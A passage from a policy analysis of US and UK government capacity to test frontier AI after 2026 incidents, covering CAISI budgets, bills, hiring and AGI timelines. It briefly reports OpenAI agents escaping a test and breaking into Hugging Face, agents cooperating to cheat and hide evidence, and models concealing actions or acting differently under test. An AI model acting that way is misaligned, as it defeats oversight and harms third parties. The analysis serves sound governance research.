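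Without the breach, there would probably have been no Senate hearing on rogue agents. Something like the accord might still have appeared, but later and without its line on hacking. As of October, the breach had not made the government more willing to use compulsion. The most forceful step was the export controls, which came a month before the breach and responded to a flaw in a model's safeguards. The breach was an actual attack on an American company, yet it led the White House to a voluntary agreement. This doesn't fit the expectation that a worse incident brings a stronger response, but it agrees with what Nohrstedt and colleagues found for natural disasters.

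### Stopping a model and judging one

Lutnick took two of the world's most capable models offline with one letter. He relied on an existing law and didn't have to consult the public or ask Congress for money. TSA had been able to give orders to pipeline companies within weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack for much the same reason.

The skills needed to judge whether the models were dangerous were largely outside the government. Amazon found the weakness in Fable, and Anthropic repaired it. Two federal officials, Chris Fall of CAISI and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, held technical meetings in Washington during the dispute. But Cairncross was also arguing with Bessent over how far the Treasury should be involved. His head of policy was about to leave, as was Sriram Krishnan, one of the main people who wrote the administration's AI policy. Axios describes these departures as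 a loss of technical expertise, and they came in the same month as the government's boldest intervention.

The breach exposed the same weakness. Senator Van Hollen's request shows that seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, he still thought federal cybersecurity agencies lacked the information to judge its models. The June order had called for classified tests of hacking ability by the start of August. Those could help, but a model that is good at hacking for its user is a different danger from agents that cooperate to cheat and hide the evidence. Hobbhahn told the Senate that researchers had no reliable way to monitor a model whose reasoning humans can't follow, a problem the government would face even if it hired every expert it wanted.

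The power to stop a model is still valuable because an order that takes effect within days could give experts time to examine a dangerous system. In June the government got about two and a half weeks. But without its own experts, a government may stop the wrong model, or allow a dangerous one back into use because the company says it has fixed the problem. Before lifting the controls, Commerce evaluated the risk that Anthropic's models would reach foreign military users, but outsiders have little way to tell how thoroughly anyone in government tested the repaired safeguards.

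The accord may even make it harder for the government to recruit. The companies promised to use independent auditors, and few people can do this work, so private auditors will compete with CAISI for the same specialists. An industry-run standards body would compete for them too and, like INPO, wouldn't have to follow civil service hiring rules.

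## Whether government AI testing bodies gained money, staff and powers

CAISI is the easiest place to check whether the incidents of 2026 gave the US government more capacity, because its main job is testing frontier models and its appropriation is public. Congress set that appropriation before either incident. According to Federal Budget IQ, the agreed spending bill gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, in addition to a wider AI programme at its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, from the budget tracker fedbudgetguy, records that President Trump signed the bill on 23 January. That was more than two months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

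On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that gave the same figure of $10 million a year. The table compares CAISI at the two dates.

| Measure | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money from Congress | Up to $10 million a year | The same |
| Staff | A small team | A small team that had lost people |
| Companies with testing agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
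| Power to compel companies | None | None |
| Public test results | Appearing regularly | Mostly halted since June |

CAISI has had slightly more to spend than its appropriation. Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding for the year at about $15 million, because it also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The loan probably explains why Transformer said UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's money while the Associated Press said eight times. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

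Transformer also reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. But many people consider CAISI's team among the strongest technical groups in Washington. It includes Paul Christiano, whose 2019 article brought the phrase "warning shot" into AI safety.

The administration has asked Congress to more than double CAISI's funding. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented to NIST's advisers in June, says the president's 2027 budget would raise it from $11 million to $28 million. The money would pay for more testing of whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, and for more analysis of Chinese models.

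Departments draft their budgets many months ahead, and NIST justified the increase by citing the White House's AI plan of July 2025, so the request should not be credited to Mythos. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told a House committee in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The same budget would expand CAISI while cutting the laboratory programmes of its parent agency, NIST, from about $844 million to $729 million.

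### Who runs CAISI

CAISI went through two directors in the four months when officials were first becoming alarmed about AI. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, then almost immediately replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department changed its mind while Burns was still being onboarded. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because it disliked Anthropic. If so, the government lost a director with first-hand knowledge of frontier models partly because of a quarrel with one company.

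Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a Commerce official saying Fall's appointment was always going to be temporary. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the department expected to name a successor "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later it had not named one. CAISI therefore had no permanent director during the Senate hearing, the companies' voluntary accord or the midterm campaign, when appointing one should have been easiest to justify.

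Meanwhile, control of the team was moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration was planning in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

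Some people think closeness to the White House could make CAISI more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. This is plausible, because CAISI had previously lost influence by being distant from the White House. In June, CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's restricted models days before the company took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. According to Transformer, neither the test nor the briefing had much effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people the president listened to.

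Critics worry that the White House could alter CAISI's findings to suit the AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. This would be less of a worry if CAISI still published its results, because outside researchers could repeat the tests and object. Without publication, they can't tell whether officials softened a finding or ignored it.

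Moving three people to another building did not increase the number of staff who can test models. It took senior staff away from a small team, and by November it had brought no new money.

### More models to test, fewer results to read

CAISI clearly gained on only one measure, its access to models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that would let CAISI test their models before release and study them afterwards. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards so that its evaluators can see what a model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

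The announcement came a month after Mythos, but CAISI's first two such agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI had since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. Mythos may have led the other three companies to sign sooner, but it is equally possible that the talks were nearly over when Anthropic announced it. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a description of the new agreements from its website without saying why, according to Transformer.

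All five agreements are voluntary, so a company can ignore CAISI's findings. The agreements also deal with models more than with how a company runs its own experiments. OpenAI's agreement with CAISI was almost two years old when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, and the public learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

In early June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while agencies carried out the new executive order. CAISI was to continue testing privately. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, named Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. Officials were worried about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Withholding the reports makes some sense, because a detailed account of what a model can do may help an attacker.

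Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish where possible, because open results help companies and independent researchers improve their own tests. He also pointed out that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned American businesses about unsafe models.

The halt was partial. On 17 July CAISI published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable such model at its release, and roughly level overall with an OpenAI model from six months earlier. The evaluators finished within 22 days of the release, which is quick for any team and good evidence that CAISI can do at least part of its job well.

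But an American agency may find it easier to publish criticism of a Chinese model than of an American one. In late November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the news item on CAISI's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped.

### Bills that have not become law

A commerce secretary created CAISI and another could close it, though a law would make that harder. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which Obernolte called "insufficient". He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise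 the amount to $100 million and one to remove a cap on the number of critical technical experts that CAISI could hire.

He said nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts CAISI needed. Transformer attributes the low figure to House rules, which stopped the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The bill, which both parties supported two months after Mythos, would still authorise $8 million a year less than the White House had already requested for 2027.

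An authorisation allows Congress to spend up to some amount, but a separate appropriation has to provide the money. Congress authorised the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 but did not fund its opening until 1997. CAISI is in a better position because it already has staff and a budget, but a statute alone would not increase either.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had also drafted a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST, and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its advice. The bill would give CAISI real new power, but it would also override many state AI laws, which most Democrats would not accept. By July it had almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

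Days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that perhaps nothing would change for a while, until "some scary thing happens" or some people get hurt. Then, he said, there might be a great deal of interest in suddenly strengthening CAISI. His prediction matches the warning-shot claim, and the breach was the kind of event he described.

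Some members of Congress took an interest after the breach. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to a major AI bill because of the breach. He hoped a committee would take up the bill in September. In October, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, senators from different parties, urged the administration to adopt mandatory safety standards and independent testing. They wanted federal agencies to test models more rigorously, including for attempts to escape a test environment (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

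The senators' request was much closer to capacity building than most of what Congress discussed after July, because agencies can't test models more rigorously without people to do it. Subramanyam's proposal attached a new problem to a bill that was already waiting, which is the pattern Kingdon describes. But containment rules would apply mainly to companies, and someone in government would still have to check whether they complied.

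None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. The 2027 appropriation for the Commerce Department was also not yet law when the Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), on 12 November, six weeks after the financial year began. The draft still carried a June date with the day left blank, which suggests that the committee had meant to finish it before the summer. The increase to $28 million was still only a request. A House version from the spring had cut NIST's laboratory programmes slightly further than the president proposed.

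The Senate bill does contain one large increase in an area close to AI policy. It would give $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The bureau received $235 million for 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Majority's summary of that year's bill. The increase is about 18 times CAISI's whole appropriation.

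This would be a real gain in government capacity if it passed, and Lutnick used the bureau's powers against Anthropic in June. But the senators say they want to protect advanced technology from foreign adversaries, a concern much older than Mythos. More export officers could also worsen the imbalance seen in June, because the government would be better at stopping a model without being better at judging whether it should.

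### Hiring people who can test models

More money alone would not solve CAISI's problems, because the government can't match AI companies' pay. In March, Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood compared federal and industry pay in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to Trump. Most federal employees could earn no more than $195,200 a year, and senior executives no more than about $250,000, while the paper put median pay for software engineers at the AI companies above $500,000. New officials may also have to sell their shares in technology companies, which for many AI researchers are worth more than their salaries.

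CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 51 people at the ordinary maximum salary if none of it went to computers, pensions, electricity or other expenses. On the same unrealistic assumption, the $28 million in the president's request would pay for about 143.

Agencies may hire AI specialists directly until 2028, without the usual ranking of candidates. Salvador and colleagues point out that this makes it easier to choose among applicants but does little to attract them. CAISI was already recruiting before the incidents, inviting AI experts to join as employees or guest researchers in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

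The most promising scheme is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management announced in December 2025. It places cohorts of 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, and more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. Evidently many technical people would work for the government if applying were easy. But few of them will have tested a frontier model, and those who learn to at CAISI may leave just as they become useful. Each agency also pays its own fellows, so a team with a $10 million budget could not take many.

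The idea predates the incidents, as does nearly everything else done about federal technical hiring. The main exception is the June order, which widened one recruitment route for cybersecurity specialists.

Meanwhile, CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, has lost nearly 1,000 employees since Trump returned to office. Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that its acting director planned to hire 300. Despite these losses, the June order gave CISA part of the job of designing classified tests for frontier models. In August, several House Democrats asked GAO to assess how much the cuts had damaged the agency.

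These losses began before Mythos, so they don't show that the response to it failed, but they make it harder to count new capacity. If CISA hires its 300 people in 2027, the increase will look like capacity built after a warning shot, although the agency will still be about 700 people smaller than in 2024. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary on Federal News Network, argued in late October that any collective action on AI had to include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting immediately.

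### How Britain got ahead

Britain built its AI testing body after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, an event that hurt nobody. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the models behind such systems, and in June it put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. When he started, the department had almost no frontier AI researchers. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international summit on AI safety. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff and had published its first test results for leading models.

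The money came about five months after the event and published results after about eighteen, which compares well with most bodies founded after earlier crises. The taskforce had several of the advantages that helped Operation Warp Speed. Sunak cared about the project personally, and the taskforce had its money before it had its staff. It also offered researchers salaries far above normal civil service pay, so it could at least compete with universities and some companies.

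The United States, where most of the leading companies are based, founded its own institute in the same month as Britain. Three years later, it has about an eighth of the British institute's money. Both governments were reacting to the same shock, so its size can't explain the difference. Political backing explains more of it. The American institute never had anything close to Britain's initial £100 million, and a change of president brought in people who suspected it of being a vehicle for regulation.

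The British institute also seems to be more useful. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their summer models, GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had discovered and none from CAISI. The comparison is not quite fair, since CAISI may have reported weaknesses that the companies kept private, but outsiders can judge a testing body by this sort of result.

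UK AISI can't compel companies to do anything either. Its influence comes from its place in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which protects British networks. It is close to political power but is still a separate institution, which is roughly what the optimists hope for CAISI.

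Nothing suggests that the incidents of 2026 changed its budget or powers. The ratios that Transformer gave in July and the Associated Press gave in November imply about the same budget. Neither ratio is precise enough to reveal a small increase, and a large one might not appear until 2027 because the British financial year starts in April. On present evidence, Britain responded to the year's incidents with capacity it had built earlier.

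A new power can also take effect soon after an incident without being a response to it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission, which includes the EU's AI Office, could fine developers of general-purpose models. That date fell 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

### Growth that outsiders cannot see

The American response may lie outside CAISI. The June order assigns classified tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, and the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. On its web page, CAISI now describes its task as leading "unclassified evaluations".

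The NSA employs many thousands of people and has its own ways of recruiting them. It could assign fifty engineers to frontier models next week without the public finding out, because the government publishes the total intelligence budget but few details. The agency was reportedly using Mythos by late April, when only about 40 organisations had access. It is quite possible that the NSA now has more people testing frontier models than CAISI does.

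A handful of borrowed analysts may just as well have written the tests in the summer and then gone back to their old jobs. CAISI's unchanged appropriation is good evidence that CAISI didn't grow, but not evidence about whether the NSA did. The NSA's silence isn't evidence of growth either, since the agency would be silent whether or not it had grown. To argue that Mythos produced a large hidden response would require some other sign of it, such as a company delaying a model because of a flaw that government testers found first.

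The congressional intelligence committees could settle part of the question by asking how many people at the NSA test frontier models full time now and how many did in January 2026. They could publish both figures without revealing how any test works.

Even a large secret team would have gaps. Tests of hacking ability would not catch agents that cooperate to cheat, and many experts on that behaviour are foreign citizens or would not want to wait months for a security clearance. Secrecy also makes poor work harder to discover, as it did at the TSA, where outsiders learned the failure rates only from leaks.

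## Whether capacity begun after an incident would be ready in time

By early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Congress had given CAISI no new money. This delay hardly matters if very powerful AI is still twenty years away, but if it was eighteen months away when the agents escaped, about a quarter of that time had passed by December.

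### Adding up the lags

Capacity that a government starts building after an incident is ready in time if

A + H + J < T

A is the time it takes to get legal authority and money, H is the number of months that hiring people adds, and J is the number of months added before those people do the job reliably. T is the time from the incident until AI is beyond their ability to judge or restrain. H and J count only added months because the stages can overlap, as they did in Operation Warp Speed.

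If a serious AI incident happened in January 2027, a reasonable middle estimate is that the capacity built in response would be ready five years later, in January 2032. That is twice as long as NASA needed, a little over half as long as the nuclear industry's inspectors needed, and the bottom of GAO's range for transforming a large organisation. Britain's AI taskforce is a good model of a faster response, with money after five months and published test results after 18. The Chemical Safety Board was much slower, and its first accident report came 166 months after the Bhopal disaster.

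The table compares these lags with three dates when AI might get ahead of officials. March 2028 is the target OpenAI gave in September 2026 for having an automated AI researcher. January 2033 represents the early 2030s, and 2047 is the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a panel of superforecasters.

| Response to a January 2027 incident | Ready by | If the deadline is March 2028 | If it is January 2033 | If it is 2047 |
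|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (18 months) | July 2028 | 4 months late | 4½ years early | At least 18 years early |
| Middling (5 years) | January 2032 | Almost 4 years late | 1 year early | At least 15 years early |
| Slow (166 months) | November 2040 | Almost 13 years late | Almost 8 years late | At least 6 years early |

With a deadline of March 2028, all three responses are late. Only a lag of less than 14 months would meet it. Operation Warp Speed was that quick, but companies had started work on the vaccines before the programme existed.

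The fast figure may also understate the time needed, because a body can publish test results before it is reliable. Delays also occur at different stages. The Chemical Safety Board spent most of its time waiting for money, whereas TSA hired quickly but took far longer to become competent. A government could therefore fund and staff a body quickly and still not have it competent by the deadline.

### Which date to believe

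OpenAI's date is a target, set about 18 months ahead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that company leaders, who have reasons to sound optimistic, had been only a little too optimistic. A good rule would have been to expect what they promised in six months to take six to 18. A rough extension of that rule to OpenAI's target puts the automated researcher between March 2028 and March 2031. The fast response would be ready in time for most of that range, but the five-year response would be too late even for the end of it.

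The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The median expert on its panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 per cent. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts also gave a 25 per cent chance that AGI would arrive by 2039, before the slow response would be ready.

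The panel was forecasting AGI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. AI could automate AI research long before it met all these criteria, so OpenAI's date and the panel's could both be right. The automation of AI research probably matters more to a testing body, because the models it has to test may then start improving much faster.

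The panel may also be too cautious. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos before the survey closed in May. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress even more than experts had.

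*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, compares several methods of forecasting when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Prediction markets and models based on computing power give central estimates in the 2030s. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI will outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters lack predictions with known outcomes to check their methods against.

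METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

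Lifland and colleagues forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecaster who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. After METR's report, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

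These forecasts change quickly. In August, the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large acceleration by November. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also published in August, Brendan Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would reach an easier milestone, being able to replace a leading company's human programmers, by January 2030. The November forecast relies heavily on an estimate for one company. Outsiders can't check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

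Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, saying that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Even if only the milder forecast is right, an incident in January 2027 would leave governments at most a year to build capacity.

### When AI speeds up its own development

The inequality treats T as fixed, but AI that does AI research could shorten it while officials are still hiring. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by academics and researchers at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates how quickly this could happen. Better AI systems do more research, which produces still better systems. This process speeds up if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, because growth in AI labour then outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Otherwise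 it fades. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, though in two of the three the uncertainty range includes values below 1.

At present, better software doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. On the average of these estimates, once AI does all the research, each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Nine doublings would then take

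4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, progress would be about ten times as fast as today. The 22 days CAISI took to assess GLM-5.2 would then bring as much progress as seven months do now, so CAISI would be publishing results about a badly outdated model.

This estimate assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else slows progress. Shortages of data or computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs of three months or more could all slow it considerably. AI might also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

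Even a milder acceleration would shorten the time available to adapt, and by more in some fields than in others. AI might improve defences against hacking as fast as it improves attacks, because both are software. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Building a government body also depends on steps that people have to carry out. AI might draft the law and even the tests in an afternoon, but Congress still has to vote and security clearances take months.

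### How uncertain steps combine

Having the capacity ready in time is the last of five steps. Before that, the incident must come early enough, and the government must interpret it correctly, provide money and authority, and find competent staff. If each step had an independent 80 per cent chance of happening, all five would happen about one time in three.

Short timelines mainly reduce the chance that the body is ready in time. If the three lags and the three deadlines in the table are equally likely, it is ready in five of the nine combinations. If each of the other steps has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, the overall chance of success is about 23 per cent. The overall chance falls to about 7 per cent if the March 2028 deadline has a probability of 80 per cent and the other two deadlines have 10 per cent each.

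The steps are surely not independent. A president who cares about AI makes both the money and the hiring more likely. Suppose that half of governments are committed and have a 95 per cent chance at each of the five steps, while the other half are indifferent and have 65 per cent. The average chance at each step is still 80 per cent, but the chance that all five succeed rises from 33 to 44 per cent, because the successes tend to occur under the same governments. With perfect correlation it would be 80 per cent.

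Early events tend to be less alarming, which slightly lowers the overall chance. Suppose a mild, early event has a 95 per cent chance at each of the two timing steps, but only 65 per cent at each of the steps for being read correctly and bringing money. If a severe event has these chances reversed and competence stays at 80 per cent, the overall chance is about 31 per cent for either event.

All these percentages are invented, but whatever the numbers are, the whole sequence can't be more likely than its least likely step. If the deadline is March 2028 and a government needs at least 18 months to build capacity, a response that starts in January 2027 will be too late, however alarmed people are and however much money they provide.

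### Clear warnings and late ones

The conflict between early and clear warnings could be much worse than in that example. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), three researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology sort the signs that humans are losing control of AI into five levels of severity. At level 3, several signs may appear together, but people can still intervene and correct course. At level 4, they may start to lose that ability. The system may be hiding what it does and working against its safety mechanisms, and it may already have done real harm. But concealment and harm are the signs most likely to convince a sceptical politician. The researchers say that people often dismiss milder signs as "glitches".

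*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. If control of an AI could not be regained, an agency founded afterwards would be useless. Gruetzemacher recommends investing in resilience immediately to limit what such an AI could attack.

Subtracting the lag from the deadline gives the latest date on which a warning can still help. For a deadline of January 2033 and a five-year lag, that date is January 2028. For a deadline of March 2028 and an 18-month lag, it was September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach. If the US government had responded to the breach as quickly as Britain responded to ChatGPT, it would have had a working body in January 2028, two months before the deadline. To do that, it would have needed to act on an ambiguous warning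 and find the money by December 2026.

A clear warning can still come early. For example, terrorists might carry out a pathogen attack with help from a model that is nowhere near escaping human control. Governments would then have more time to build capacity, though they might blame only the terrorists.

### Slowing AI to buy time

Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI progress, but they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The fast response in the table would miss a March 2028 deadline by only four months. Halving the pace of progress from the day of the incident would extend the time available from 14 months to 28 and move the deadline to May 2029. That would be enough time for the fast response but not for the five-year one.

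A government can order a stop without many experts, as the Commerce Department did with its export controls in June, but maintaining one is harder. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests limiting how fast capabilities may grow, pausing particular research in data centres, and preparing ways to verify that companies and other countries comply. Officials would need people who can tell what a data centre is doing and whether a model has improved more than the limit allows. The paper also warns that a government could abuse badly designed powers to slow down every company except its favourite.

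Slowing AI development could plausibly make up for a delay of several months. But if the response takes five years and the deadline is 2028, a pause would have to last almost four years, through at least one presidential election. A government that fears China will overtake it might end the pause before the new staff are ready.

### Borrowing the companies' staff

Britain's taskforce spent 13 of its 18 months hiring people and producing its first published results. If borrowed experts could cut those 13 months to six, the whole process would take 11 months, and a response to an incident in January 2027 would be ready that December, three months before OpenAI's target date.

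METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can do this kind of job quickly, since its staff took only months to reach a conclusion about one of the most closely guarded subjects in the industry. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but it could not show them that material. A government that borrowed experts would need a law giving them and its own officials access to everything.

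Independent auditors or government evaluators could also work inside the companies permanently, as US nuclear inspectors do at power plants. Auditors inside OpenAI might have noticed 1,200 agents sharing a message board.

In an emergency, though, a company would need its best people to contain its own systems. It might lend engineers to help with a rival's accident, but it probably wouldn't lend them to investigate its own. There could also be fewer useful experts, because people who take less part in AI research may lose the skills and opportunities to find problems. Borrowing experts also doesn't speed up legislation or funding, and someone with legal power still has to listen to them and act.

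### Preparing before the incident

A government can also do the slow parts of building capacity before an incident. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses three scenarios to assess how ready the US government was. In these scenarios, a company loses control of AI that does its own research, a foreign power steals a model, and people use a freely available model to make biological weapons. The paper examines how officials would find out about each one, what they could do, and where the response might fail.

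Part of the loss-of-control scenario has since come close to happening. Before the crisis in that scenario, AI makes the company's research two to three times faster, and the next model makes it ten times faster. METR's estimate for Anthropic is at the bottom of the two-to-three range.

Wasil and colleagues found weaknesses at every stage. Companies did not have to report dangerous abilities they noticed outside formal safety tests. A junior official who heard about one might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why AI that does AI research is a security problem. In an emergency, the government might have only days or weeks to act. They recommended regular interviews with the companies' employees, a hotline with trained staff, inspectors inside the companies, an emergency preparedness office and regular drills. Two years later, the Hugging Face breach exposed the same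 weakness in detection.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) describe similar problems across governments and industry in detecting, escalating and containing such incidents. They found no consensus on the best warning signs. Detection depended largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. There was no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns.

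In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha and colleagues collected scenarios of loss of control, seizures of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid planning for one particular emergency, they chose scenarios that differed as much as possible, for example in whether anyone intended the harm. They then listed 65 things a government might have to do. For each one they rated, they asked whether it would help in a given scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

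Of the 13 capabilities that could be rated, 12 would take longer to get ready than the crisis would last, so they would need advance preparation. Existing institutions could partly cope with biological attacks and cyberattacks, but much less with a loss of control over AI. These results are tentative because each capability received at most two ratings. Even so, they support two inexpensive steps. A government could now choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check which companies and allied regulators its officials could rely on in an emergency.

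China has a general system for emergencies, which it divides into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In February 2025 it added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compared China's rules with foreign laws and company policies and found preparation for AI catastrophes underdeveloped. The paper recommends that regulators require developers to commit in advance to specific safeguards once a model reaches a given level of danger. Officials would then not have to write a rule after an incident, but they would need to check that developers complied. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish such policies, but eight of them had failed to do so.

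Governments can also rehearse for an AI crisis. RAND runs exercises called Day After AGI, which simulate a meeting of the president's top security advisers during such a crisis. Participants in an exercise like this could learn in an afternoon that nobody has the authority to switch off a server.

Officials could also agree beforehand on what would make them act. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising any plan based on long timelines once AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. The two measures differ, but a government that adopted the trigger Sarma and colleagues suggest might have to act on it soon.

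Passing the law and setting aside the money in advance would save the fast response most of the five months that Britain needed to get funding. A fast response to an incident in January 2027 would then be ready around March 2028. Hiring beforehand would save more time, but a government that started from nothing in December 2026 and moved at Britain's pace would not be ready until June 2028. On the shortest timelines, it may also be too late to prepare anything now beyond the cheap steps.

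Preparing now is good policy, but it doesn't support the claim that a warning shot would trigger rapid capacity building. A government that prepares beforehand is relying on an incident to make it use capacity it already has.

### Timelines on which the objection holds

The objection that capacity would come too late is very strong if AI automates AI research by about 2028 and nobody slows it down. To be ready in time, a government would have to build a testing body faster than Britain did, or already have most of one.

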